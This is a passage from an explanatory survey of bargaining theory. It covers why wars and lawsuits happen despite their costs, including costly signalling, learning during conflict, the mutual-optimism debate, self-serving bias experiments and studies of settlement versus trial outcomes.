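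A risk of war works better. Suppose A responds to a demand for 0.8 by fighting 60 percent of the time. A weak B that bluffs would average 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as it could get without bluffing. A strong B would average 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68. War is worth twice as much to a strong B, so it can accept a risk that makes bluffing pointless for a weak B.

Fearon lists five common ways for leaders to back up a threat: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and putting themselves in a position where they would be punished politically at home for backing down. Mobilisation can distinguish resolute leaders from bluffers because it puts their reputation at stake, and a leader who doesn't want to fight has more to fear from having to choose between war and a humiliating retreat. But retreating would also humiliate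 a leader who meant the threat. If the other side doesn't give way, that leader may now prefer war to terms they would have accepted a week earlier. Public threats that voters would punish a leader for abandoning carry the same danger, as do promises to allies. Weapons are different because the state bears most of their cost whether or not there is a war. A state that is prepared to use them gets more for its money, but they seem less useful as proof of resolve.

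Costly signals can increase the risk of war as well as reduce it. Both sides may send them at once, each hoping the other will give in. Fearon argues that relatively few of these signals committed both sides to war in 1914, because leaders believed that striking first would give them a large advantage.

Slantchev and Tarar examine whether states could avoid the danger by agreeing to keep talking. In this version of their model, A can always respond to a refusal with another offer, and B can't start a war unless A lets the refusal stand. War never occurs, but A never concedes anything, however strong B is. A also learns nothing from B's refusals, because a weak B can refuse as safely as a strong one.

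A state may fight over something minor to signal to its other opponents that it isn't easy to push around. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Fearon suggests that the Finns and the Chechens fought much larger opponents for a similar reason, to build a reputation for being hard to subdue. A deal might have avoided the war but damaged that reputation.

### Learning by fighting

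So far we have treated war as a single gamble that ends the bargaining. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objects that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they could still fight. A theory of war should therefore explain why the parties had to fight before they could agree. Wagner treats fighting as part of the bargaining, with a settlement possible at any point.

Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and learns more from each battle. A strong B wins each battle with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.4. A should raise its estimate that B is strong from 50 to 64 percent if B wins the first battle, and lower it to 33 percent if A wins. After three straight victories for B, the estimate would be 84 percent. If the earlier threshold of 0.6 still applied, A would offer B the better terms after losing the first battle.

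Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, combines this kind of learning with bargaining. The two states take turns to make offers and fight a battle after each refusal. Each battle moves one side closer to total victory, and one state doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. If both states care enough about the future, the war goes as follows:

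1. The uninformed state makes an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. If the opponent refuses, they fight a battle.
2. A moderately strong opponent now proposes terms that the uninformed state accepts. A very strong one makes a demand that it knows the other side will reject, and they fight again.
3. The uninformed state, which now knows that it faces a very strong opponent, makes an offer that the opponent accepts.

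A state that has just won a battle can demand better terms, which helps explain why armies often push for a last gain before an armistice. States learn about each other mostly from the bargaining, though. Battlefield evidence is harder to fake, because a weak state can refuse an offer to look strong but can't choose to win battles. But it is also much noisier, and no run of victories proves that a state is strong. In Slantchev's model, the first refusal rules out a weak opponent, because a weak opponent would rather accept than keep fighting.

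Slantchev's "Principle of Convergence" is that fighting stops being useful once the two sides agree closely enough on how likely the possible outcomes are. They don't have to agree on who would win. This fits with wars usually ending in a settlement well before either army collapses. It also means that a state can rationally start a war it doesn't expect to win. If its opponent overestimates its own strength, a short war followed by a settlement may bring the state better terms than peace would have. Wars last longer in the model when the uninformed state is less sure how strong its opponent is, since there is more to learn and a strong opponent has more to gain by proving its strength.

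In Robert Powell's 2004 model, an earlier version of which Slantchev discusses, only the uninformed state makes offers. Each refusal can lead to a round of fighting in which either side might collapse. The uninformed state starts with a low offer and gradually raises it, so weaker opponents settle early and stronger ones hold out. Because the chance of collapse is fixed, the uninformed state can only become more pessimistic about its opponent as the war goes on. In Slantchev's model, a victory can make the uninformed state more optimistic again, even after the opponent has refused an offer.

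These models suggest that the parties should be exchanging offers constantly, but Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, observes that virtually all civil wars and wars between states include long periods without serious offers. One reason may be that accepting an offer reveals too much. If a rebel group accepts modest terms, the government learns that the group is weak and may cut the terms further. A weak group that expects this has a reason to refuse, so the government can no longer use its offers to tell weak groups from strong ones. Slantchev similarly argues that governments may avoid wartime talks because a willingness to talk reveals so much.

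### Learning during a lawsuit

A lawsuit also produces information before it reaches judgment. An early ruling, which neither side controls, is the closest equivalent to a battle. Discovery also lets each side require the other to hand over documents and answer questions, whereas no army has to show the enemy its war plans.

Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Joel Sobel (1989) in which the claimant knows its damages and the defendant knows how strong the case against it is. The defendant makes an offer. If the claimant refuses, the defendant has to reveal what it knows, and the claimant then makes a final demand. Sobel found that this required disclosure always makes a trial less likely, and that it helps the claimant and hurts the defendant. If both sides had to reveal everything before they bargained, every case in the model would settle. In practice discovery costs money and litigants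 can manipulate it, so some information stays private.

Motions before trial can work as signals. In intellectual property cases, claimants often ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the defendant's conduct while the case continues. Thomas Jeitschko and Byung-Cheol Kim (2013) modelled a claimant who knows its damages and must decide whether such a motion is worth the expense. Only claimants with large enough damages file one, so the defendant can infer from a filing that the damages are large. If both sides also learn about the merits from the court's decision, settlement becomes more likely overall.

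However, compared with a ruling that reveals nothing, a refusal makes settlement more likely and a grant makes it less likely. This fits Bebchuk's model, in which higher stakes make settlement less likely. When the claimant's chance of winning rises, the defendant's uncertainty about the damages involves more money, while the cost of a trial stays the same.

Learning also uses up the savings that make a settlement attractive. In the example of Bebchuk's model with J = 100, half of defendants went to trial when a trial cost 30 in total. Suppose the parties have already spent 10 of that on discovery, so settling would save only 20. If they learned nothing, two thirds of defendants would go to trial. If discovery halved the range of possible odds, from 60 percentage points wide to 30, only one third would. Learning therefore makes trial less likely only if the uncertainty shrinks faster than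 the remaining costs.

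## Can two rational parties both expect to win?

Blainey blames wars on "conflicting estimates" of bargaining power, and leaders do often sound confident just before a war. According to *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs 2020), when Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, a step that was certain to start a European war, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Debs points out that it isn't clear how rational countries could both be optimistic, because an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that the enemy is strong.

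### Why disagreement should not last

Suppose again that a rights holder puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, the developer puts that chance at 30 percent, and each knows the other's figure. If they have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same belief given the same information, the gap must come from evidence that only one of them has seen. John Harsanyi built his theory of games with private information on the assumption of a common prior in the 1960s.

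The rights holder should therefore take the developer's 30 percent as a sign that the developer knows something bad for the claim, and lower its own estimate. By the same reasoning, the developer should raise its estimate. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two such estimates must be equal once they are common knowledge, even if neither party reveals its evidence. Common knowledge means that each party knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

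*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) applies this kind of reasoning to war and illustrates it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then decide simultaneously whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins one point, the other loses one, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

If Bob would play any number, playing a 4 looks worthwhile for Alice, because she would beat three of his possible numbers and lose to only two. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will play only if he has at least a 4. Alice could then at best tie with a 4, so she should decline. Once neither of them plays with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they should decline with a 5 as well. Only sixes are left, and since two sixes tie and both players pay the fee, nobody plays, whatever they roll.

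### The no-war theorem

Fey and Ramsay's theorem extends this result to any dispute that meets these conditions:

- The two sides have a common prior and draw every correct conclusion from what they know.
- Fighting is costly, and both sides know when a war is about to happen.
- War happens only if both sides choose to fight.
- Either side can choose a peaceful settlement instead. Its terms may depend on facts that only one side knows, but not on which side backed down.

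Under these conditions, war never happens in equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy.

The proof is short. Take all the situations in which the two sides would end up at war. A chooses to fight in each of them, so given whatever A knows, fighting must look at least as good to it as settling. This must also be true on average across all of these situations, and the same goes for B. On average, then:

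- A's chance of winning, minus A's cost, is at least A's share of the settlement.
- B's chance of winning, minus B's cost, is at least B's share of the settlement.

The chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares, so adding the two lines together shows that 1 minus the total cost of war is at least 1. This is impossible if war costs anything. The proof depends on war being public, because A and B are then averaging over the same set of situations.

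The theorem still holds if leaders ignore bad news or miss what an opponent's silence implies, but it can fail if a leader rules out something that is true.

Fey and Ramsay chose their conditions to isolate mutual optimism, and they don't claim that every crisis meets them. They reason that if mutual optimism causes wars at all, it should do so when both sides have to agree to fight. They also accept that private information can lead to war in other ways. In the earlier single-offer model, A would prefer to raise its offer once a strong B has refused, so Fey and Ramsay attribute the war to A being unable to change its first offer.

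### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar object that the theorem lets one side force peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war over a good worth 1, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.25. War is then worth 0.25 to each. If the available settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, B would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules A can choose the settlement and B must accept it. Neither side has any private information, so the peace doesn't depend on their beliefs. In a real crisis, A would have to offer B at least 0.25 to avoid war.

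Slantchev and Tarar also reject the comparison with betting. Someone who agrees to a bet reveals that they expect to win, though they would rather hide it, because there is no reason to accept a bet you expect to lose. A threat of war reveals much less because it may be a bluff, so a strong party in a crisis can't prove its strength even though it would like to.

In the single-offer model, Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic if it is strong, and A optimistic if it thinks a strong B is unlikely enough to make a low offer worth the risk. With the numbers used earlier, A is optimistic when it puts the chance of a strong B below 60 percent. War happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. Either side could prevent it, A by making a generous offer or B by accepting a low one.

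Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that this definition is circular, because the threshold for A's optimism is the point at which A starts making offers that risk war. The earlier example supports them. When A thought B was equally likely to be strong or weak, it put its own chance of winning at only 45 percent, yet it would count as optimistic. They add that B knows the true odds in this model, so it can't be optimistic about them. They argue that mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information, and they show that with even a tiny amount of uncertainty about A's strength, optimism and war no longer coincide exactly.

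### War without optimism, and optimism without war

Fey and Ramsay's examples give both sides private information and let either side start a war alone. If neither does, each keeps half of the good. In one example, each country has poison gas, gas masks or neither, with equal probability, and knows only its own equipment. A country with gas beats one with neither 90 percent of the time, but loses to one with masks 70 percent of the time. In all other wars, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning.

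Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Averaged over all possible opponents, a country with gas or masks wins 57 percent of the time, so it expects about 0.52 from war, slightly more than the 0.5 it gets from peace. A country with neither expects only 0.32 from war. Countries with gas or masks are therefore optimistic, if optimism means expecting more from war than from peace based on a country's own information.

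However, a country's decision matters only if its opponent isn't going to attack anyway. In the game's only equilibrium, countries with gas attack and the others don't. A country deciding whether to attack should therefore assume that its opponent has masks or neither:

- With gas, it would win 30 percent of the time against masks and 90 percent against neither. Attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it attacks.
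- With masks, it would have an even chance against either opponent. Attacking is worth 0.45, so it keeps the peace. It looked strong on average only because it does well against gas, and an opponent with gas would attack anyway.
- With neither, it would also have an even chance, so it keeps the peace too.

| Match-up | Who is optimistic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gas against gas | Both | War |
| Gas against masks | Both | War |
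| Masks against masks | Both | Peace |
| Gas against neither | Only the country with gas | War |
| Masks against neither | Only the country with masks | Peace |
| Neither against neither | Nobody | Peace |

Mutual optimism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for war in this example. Fey and Ramsay compare the reasoning to the winner's curse in auctions. If an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, the winner is usually someone who overestimated its value. A sensible bidder considers what the item is likely to be worth if their bid is the highest, and bids less. Similarly, a country has to consider what kind of opponent it is likely to face if that opponent holds back.

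This inference can also start wars that nobody is optimistic about. In the other example, a third of countries have a hidden weakness and lose to sound countries 65 percent of the time, while all other wars are even. With costs of 0.1, war looks worse than peace to everyone at first. But if sound countries are expected to attack, an opponent that holds back must be weak, and attacking a weak country is worth 0.55 to a sound one. Sound countries therefore attack, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. In another equilibrium, nobody attacks.

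More generally, Fey and Ramsay show that if either side can start a war and the peace terms don't depend on what the two sides do, the possibility that only one country is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war. Every equilibrium with wars also includes some wars without mutual optimism. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are in, although either could have switched it on alone.

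Even when the countries can bargain over the terms, they may fight when their expected payoffs from war add up to less than the whole good. Suppose the good is worth 1, each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting, win or lose. A strong country beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and countries of equal strength have even chances. A strong country then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.3, so their expectations add up to more than the whole good only when both are strong. But in every equilibrium of the single-offer game, a strong country refuses whatever it is offered, even by a weak one.

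### Where the debate stands

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, still hold that mutual optimism is never necessary for war when either side can start one. They also report a 2016 finding that, in the bargaining model, mutual optimism under various definitions is never both necessary and sufficient for war, and is sometimes neither.

Both camps agree that private information can cause war, so much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call optimism. Slantchev and Tarar are right that the 2007 theorem assumes an unusual kind of peace, one that an unwilling opponent has to accept. But the later examples don't rely on that assumption, and they weaken Blainey's version. If the parties are rational and have a common prior, the sum of their initial estimates is a poor guide to whether they will fight.

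The celebrations of July 1914 don't prove that German leaders were confident of winning, either. Fey and Ramsay quote Moltke, the German chief of staff, who thought Germany had to fight before a conflict with Russia became harder to survive. This is a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when leaders doubt they will win. German leaders also didn't want to look like the aggressor, so they could have welcomed Russia's mobilisation without being sure of victory.

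### Optimists without a common prior

People may fail to make the inferences that these theorems require. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, shows how this can lead both sides to overestimate what they would get from war. Suppose two players each own either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes everything. A rich player beats a poor one 80 percent of the time, and equally wealthy players have even chances. Before costs, a rich player should expect 90 from war, because half the time it has an even chance of 200 and half the time it has an 80 percent chance of 100. A naive player multiplies its average chance of winning, 65 percent, by the average prize of 150, and gets 97.5. It overlooks that the prize is larger when the opponent is harder to beat. A poor player who makes the same mistake expects 17.5 instead of 10.

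The parties may also reason correctly but start from different prior beliefs. A rights holder that puts its chance of winning at 70 percent can then know that the developer honestly puts it at 30 percent and still keep its own estimate, because it considers the developer's figure a mistake, not evidence. The stubborn litigants in the early models behave this way. Fey and Ramsay proved in 2007 that this approach is formally equivalent to assuming that people share a prior but process information badly. Every game of one kind has a counterpart of the other. In both, mutual optimism can lead to war, given certain kinds of mistakes or differences in priors.

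Even so, optimists sometimes agree. In an example from Ali (2006), two people have two rounds to divide a dollar, and one of them is chosen at random to make the offer in each round. If they don't agree in the first round, the dollar shrinks to 60 cents, and whoever makes the second offer can take all of it. If each is certain that they will make that offer, each will demand at least 60 cents in the first round, and they can't agree because their demands add up to more than a dollar.

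Yildiz, in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, found that this argument fails if the parties stay optimistic for long enough. If the example has a third round, and the dollar keeps shrinking at the same rate, the parties know at the start that they would fail to agree in the second round. Waiting therefore means waiting for the third, when only 36 cents will be left. Each will accept 36 cents, so they agree in the first round.

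Adding more rounds doesn't bring the delay back. Someone who expects to make the next offer also knows that the other person is hopeful about later rounds and won't settle for much less than 40 cents on the dollar, so making that offer is worth much less than the whole dollar. If the dollar shrank by only a tenth each round, there would have to be eight possible rounds instead of three for the parties to agree immediately.

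In this model, the parties are optimistic about who will get to make offers, and neither has an outside option such as going to court. A trial is more like the last round of Ali's example. The judge's decision doesn't depend on how much the other side is willing to concede, so each side can expect to do very well.

### Waiting to persuade

Yildiz later gave another reason for delay, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004). People who believe they are right also expect events to prove them right. If they think the other side will learn from those events, they have a reason to wait for a better deal.

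Suppose the rights holder puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, the developer puts the rights holder's chance at 30 percent, and both think an early ruling has an 80 percent chance of favouring the eventual winner. A ruling for the rights holder would raise the developer's estimate to 63 percent, and a ruling against it would lower that estimate to 10 percent. The rights holder thinks a favourable ruling is more likely, so it expects the developer's estimate to rise to 43 percent on average. On a $10 million claim, that would add $1.3 million to what the developer would pay. The developer expects the rights holder's estimate to fall to 57 percent on average. Both therefore have a reason to wait if waiting costs little.

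The parties can't both be right about which way the ruling will go, but a ruling in either direction would narrow the gap between their estimates from 40 percentage points to 27. A second ruling in the same direction would narrow it to 10. With total trial costs of $2 million, they could settle once the gap fell below 20 points. If the two rulings went in opposite directions, the gap would return to 40 points.

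They might also avoid the wait by betting on their disagreement. Yildız shows in *Bargaining over Risky Assets* that optimists can agree immediately if they can make every trade that would benefit them both. Suppose a ruling in someone else's case will settle the same legal question. The developer could agree to pay $10 million if that ruling favours rights holders and nothing if it doesn't. The rights holder would expect to receive $7 million, instead of $6 million from its own trial after costs. The developer would expect to pay $3 million instead of $4 million.

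### Can the theory predict a particular fight?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that even with a correct theory of this kind, we couldn't predict which crises will end in war. A's offer already reflects whatever A knows about B, so whether B accepts depends on what A doesn't know, and outside observers rarely know it either. Gartzke compares a state to an archer who allows for everything that usually affects an arrow's flight. When the arrow still misses, the cause is different each time and nobody can predict it.

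Gartzke illustrates this with Fearon's $100 example. War would cost A $20, while B's cost could be anything from zero to some maximum, and only B knows it. In Gartzke's solution, A demands the most that B would accept if its costs were average, so war and peace are equally likely. Gartzke concludes that the best forecasts of which crises will become wars should be right about as often as a coin toss.

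But the even odds don't follow from the example. If B's cost could be as high as $50, A would demand $75 under Gartzke's rule and receive $52.50 on average. A would do better by demanding $65, which would give it $54.50 on average and lead to war only 30 percent of the time. If B's cost couldn't exceed $20, A's best demand would be $50, which B would always accept. The risk of war therefore depends on the costs and on how uncertain A is about them, and researchers can sometimes estimate both.

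Gartzke is still right on the more basic point that two disputes that look identical from outside can end differently. Gartzke accepts that the theory can help to identify states unlikely to fight, and to compare groups of states that differ in how well they can signal their strength. Testing the theory requires a large sample that includes crises that ended peacefully. Likewise, we can learn little about why some lawsuits went to judgment unless we can compare them with similar cases that settled.

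The argument also assumes that the parties' beliefs are right on average. If the parties make predictable mistakes, an observer who knows about those mistakes could forecast better than they can. Gartzke quotes Fearon making this point about leaders, and experiments on biased prediction test whether people make such mistakes.

### The version that fits a lawsuit

A rights holder can sue without the developer's consent, and the developer can't end the case by imposing a settlement. Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem therefore doesn't apply to lawsuits. Models in which one side can start the fight alone are closer to lawsuits, especially those that include bargaining, because the parties can negotiate the price of a settlement.

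The chance of winning is a common value, so the lesson of the winner's curse applies here too. A developer that has made the same offer to many rights holders should expect those who refuse to have stronger cases than average. If it judges their claims by the average, it will overestimate its chance of winning in court.

This reasoning is weaker when the parties disagree about the law. Both sides know the same law, and discovery has shown them much of the same evidence, so their disagreement is more likely to come from different priors than from private information. Each side can know exactly what the other thinks, remain confident, and wait for the next ruling to prove it right.

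## What do experiments and real disputes show?

If both sides know the same law and have seen the same evidence, private information can't explain why each expects to win. People may instead interpret evidence in favour of their own side. In the early 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer began to test this by having students negotiate a lawsuit from identical files.

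### One case file, two predictions

The file came from a real case in Texas where a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Nobody saw the moment of impact, the driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, and the motorcyclist may have been careless too. The students worked in pairs, one playing the claimant and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had too. The researchers told them that a judge had already decided the case from the same file, but did not reveal the award, which was $30,560.

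Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and named a settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a small bonus. The students then had 30 minutes to settle, with each $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. Every five minutes they submitted sealed bids. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the pair tried again, up to a total of $25,000 each. Pairs that never settled received the judge's decision.

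According to a survey by McAdams (1998), claimants in the first version of the experiment, published in 1993, predicted an award that was on average $14,527 higher than defendants predicted. The two sides' estimates of a fair settlement differed by $17,709. The further apart a pair's views were, the less likely they were to settle.

Private information can't produce such a gap, because neither student had any evidence that the other lacked, and both knew it. Different prior beliefs can't easily produce it either. Some students may have thought judges are hard on motorcyclists, but the researchers assigned roles at random, so such beliefs should have been equally common on both sides. Random mistakes like those in Posner's example would average out. A large average gap in each side's own favour must therefore come from the role.

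This alone didn't prove that the bias stopped people from settling, because stubborn students might both exaggerate their case and refuse to compromise. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) therefore varied when the students learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and others just before negotiating, after they had read it and made their predictions. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 72 percent settled, compared with 94 percent of those who found out later. The two sides' predictions differed only when they knew their roles while reading. People seem to interpret evidence selectively as they read it, and to find it harder to distort a judgment they have already made.

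### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students, who all knew their roles from the start. They asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award.

| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
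| Claimant's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Across both groups, the average gap was $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among pairs who didn't. This seems to fit the no-deal condition, but not perfectly. A pair that never settled paid $50,000 in fees between them, so at the start only a gap larger than that would have ruled out a deal for students who cared about their average payoff. The average gap among pairs who didn't settle was smaller than that, so at least some of them could have settled in the first round on terms that both expected to be better than waiting for the judge. By the last round they had already paid all the fees, so even a small gap was enough to prevent a deal. Optimism explains why they couldn't agree at the end better than it explains why they let the fees build up.

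In earlier work by the same researchers, just warning students about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. The 1997 instructions asked students for a list, but also told them that claimants' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants' and that large differences led to costly failures. Some students may have settled partly because they could tell what the researchers hoped to see.

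### Does the bias hold up outside the first experiments?

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. The researchers consider the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the original result against the new data, favours the hypothesis that it makes no difference when students learn their roles. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that students who knew their roles gave more weight to the arguments on their own side, and that this accounted for the entire fall in settlements.

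*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports the largest test, in which 468 students from twelve American law schools each acted as a lawyer for one side of the motorcycle case. All the amounts were raised by half to allow for inflation. Without a list of weaknesses, the claimant's lawyers predicted an award only $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did, or about $5,400 in the original case. That gap could plausibly be chance, but the two sides' views of a fair settlement clearly differed, by $16,351.

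Listing weaknesses removed the gap in predicted awards but barely changed the gap in what the two sides considered fair, which was still $15,684. The students could apparently forecast a judge's decision reasonably well and still believe that their client deserved better. Both kinds of bias were stronger in students who scored high on a personality test of discomfort with ambiguity.

Paying people for accurate predictions doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which students played prosecutors or defence lawyers and could earn €100 for predicting the court's ruling accurately. Their predictions still favoured their own side. This makes it less likely that students in these experiments were only pretending to be confident.

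Practising lawyers also tend to be too hopeful about their own cases, but Spamann (2024) points out that lawyers choose whom to work for, so a lawyer who already thinks employers are usually in the right may end up defending them. Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin avoided this problem by studying law students who were randomly assigned to sides in a moot court competition. On average, each side believed that the law favoured it. In a separate study, researchers asked practising lawyers with real cases why they might fail to reach their goals, but this did not reduce overconfidence. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in a case may be harder to persuade.

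### Private information in the laboratory

Testing private information requires the opposite design, in which one side knows something the other doesn't. In *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*, Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019) report a game in which two players divide a sum of $1 to $6. Each whole-dollar amount is equally likely, and only one player knows which it is. They have ten seconds to agree on how much the uninformed player gets, and they communicate only by moving a cursor along a scale. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each participant played 120 rounds. The sessions took place first at two universities in California and later in Taiwan.

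The players reached a deal in only 61 to 66 percent of rounds, depending on the version, even though every failure wasted money. Deals were more common when there was more to divide. The theory predicts this, for the same reason that defendants in Reinganum and Wilde's model have to refuse some large demands. If informed players could claim the amount was small without ever causing a failure, they would all do so.

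In one possible equilibrium, the players split every amount equally, and the chance of a deal rises from two in seven when there is $1 to certainty when there is $6. A player with $6 can admit it and keep $3. The same player could pretend to have $5, give away $2.50 and keep $3.50, but would get a deal only six times in seven. That averages $3.50 × 6/7 = $3, so the player gains nothing by lying.

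Averaged over the six amounts, this equilibrium predicts deals in 64 percent of rounds, close to the actual rate. Another equilibrium, in which the players waste less money, predicts 80 percent. Neither fits completely. The players often split the money equally, but when there was more than $3, the uninformed player's share also levelled off somewhat, as the second equilibrium predicts.

Some failures would probably have happened even without private information. In older experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, theory predicted no disagreements, yet between 10 and 20 percent of negotiations failed, apparently because the players disagreed about which split was the obvious one. When people with private information can talk freely, they reach agreement more often than the theory predicts and reveal more than is in their interest. The theory's predictions are much more accurate when each person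 can make only a single offer without talking. Fearon's result that costless announcements change nothing may therefore underestimate how much talking helps, though students dividing a few dollars have little reason to deceive each other.

Camerer and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict failures to agree from the players' offers and the timing of their moves. It did about as well as a model given the amount of money, and its accuracy improved as the deadline approached. This suggests that an observer can sometimes do better than Gartzke's coin toss by watching how a negotiation unfolds. Near the deadline, the players' opening positions still helped to predict the outcome, even after allowing for their latest offers.

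### Why the cases that reach trial are unusual

Researchers who study real lawsuits usually see the cases that went to judgment, since most settlements leave little public record. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that these cases differ systematically from the ones that settle.

Suppose a driver is liable for an accident if the car was going faster than 50 miles an hour. Each side estimates the speed, and each estimate is 4 miles an hour too high or too low, with equal probability. Each side treats its own estimate as correct. If the true speed was 60, each estimate is 56 or 64, so both sides expect the claimant to win, and they settle. If it was 40, both expect the defendant to win, and the claimant drops the case or settles for very little.

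If the true speed was 52, however, the claimant may estimate 56 and the defendant 48. Each then expects to win, and they go to trial. This happens one time in four. The chance is the same if the true speed was 48, when the claimant may estimate 52 and the defendant 44. Only accidents at speeds between 46 and 54 miles an hour can lead to a trial.

Now take 1,000 disputes with the following speeds:

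| True speed (mph) | Disputes | Trials | Claimant wins at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 46 | 810 | 0 | – |
| 46 to 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 to 54 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Above 54 | 110 | 0 | – |

Claimants would win 15 percent of the disputes if all went to trial, but they win half of the 20 disputes that do. If the legislature lowered the limit to 40, the accidents close to 40 would become the doubtful ones. Claimants would again win about half of the trials, as long as similar numbers of drivers were just above and just below the new limit. The share of trials that claimants win is therefore weak evidence of whether the law favours them.

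The 50 percent prediction depends on both sides having equal stakes and forecasting equally well. A doctor who fears for their reputation, for example, will settle more of the doubtful cases and win most of those that go to trial. Private information on one side can also shift the figure, as in the earlier example of Bebchuk's model, where claimants won 35 percent of trials.

The evidence supports Priest and Klein's general argument better than their prediction of a 50 percent success rate. McAdams describes an experiment by Robert Thomas (1995) in which students received an imperfect estimate of what a court would decide. As predicted, disputes close to the line between winning and losing went to trial more often. But Theodore Eisenberg tested the theory on federal court records in 1990 and found that claimants' success rates varied widely between types of case, with many far from 50 percent.

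### Comparing offers with verdicts

Priest and Klein's account also implies that claimants and defendants are equally likely to regret going to trial. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, tested this with 2,054 California cases from 2002 to 2005 by comparing each side's last settlement proposal with what the judge, jury or arbitrator later awarded. They counted an error by the claimant if the award was no higher than the defendant's last offer, and by the defendant if it was at least as high as the claimant's last demand.

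| Who made an error | Share of cases | Average offer | Average demand | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 |
| Defendant | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 |
| Neither | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 |

Claimants made errors far more often, but their errors cost $43,100 on average, compared with $1.14 million for defendants. Three earlier samples from the same court reporter, going back to the 1980s, had shown a similar imbalance in error rates. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud, who collected two of them, concluded that the theoretical models were "quite alien to actual litigation". In the 2008 study, a lawyer's experience made little difference to the error rate. The type of case mattered more, as did whether a judge, jury or arbitrator decided it.

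These errors do not prove that the parties were overconfident, because a gamble that usually loses can still be worth taking. Across all the cases in the table, the average award was about $536,000, while the defendant's last offer averaged $112,000 and the claimant's last demand averaged $667,000. A few very large awards strongly influence these averages. Before legal fees, claimants won more on average than they had turned down, and defendants paid less than claimants had demanded, so neither side's refusal looks foolish on average. A settlement between the offer and the demand could still have saved both sides the cost of a trial.

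The last offers are also bargaining positions. A defendant who offers $50,000 may expect to lose $200,000 and hope that the claimant gives in first. Kiser and colleagues excluded cases that settled, which left the disputes in which somebody was most likely to be wrong, so we can't tell from their figures how often lawyers in general misjudge a case.

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who collected the third earlier sample, favored an explanation based on attitudes to risk. People often choose a sure gain over a gamble but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. A settlement offer is a sure gain to the claimant and a sure loss to the defendant, so defendants may take cases to trial even when their forecasts are accurate. Such behavior would violate Fearon's assumption that neither side is risk-seeking. A desire for vindication seems to matter less. When Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers about why their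 cases had gone to trial, only three mentioned it.

### Inferring what people believed

Court records rarely contain the parties' own predictions, so some researchers infer them from what the parties did. Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang (2019), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, estimated how optimistic doctors and patients were in medical malpractice suits by fitting a bargaining model to the outcomes. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* lists their work among the studies that link failed settlements to mutual optimism. The method measures optimism in real disputes, but the estimate depends on the model. If some of these suits went to trial because one side had private information or liked risk, researchers using a model that leaves this out could mistake it for optimism.

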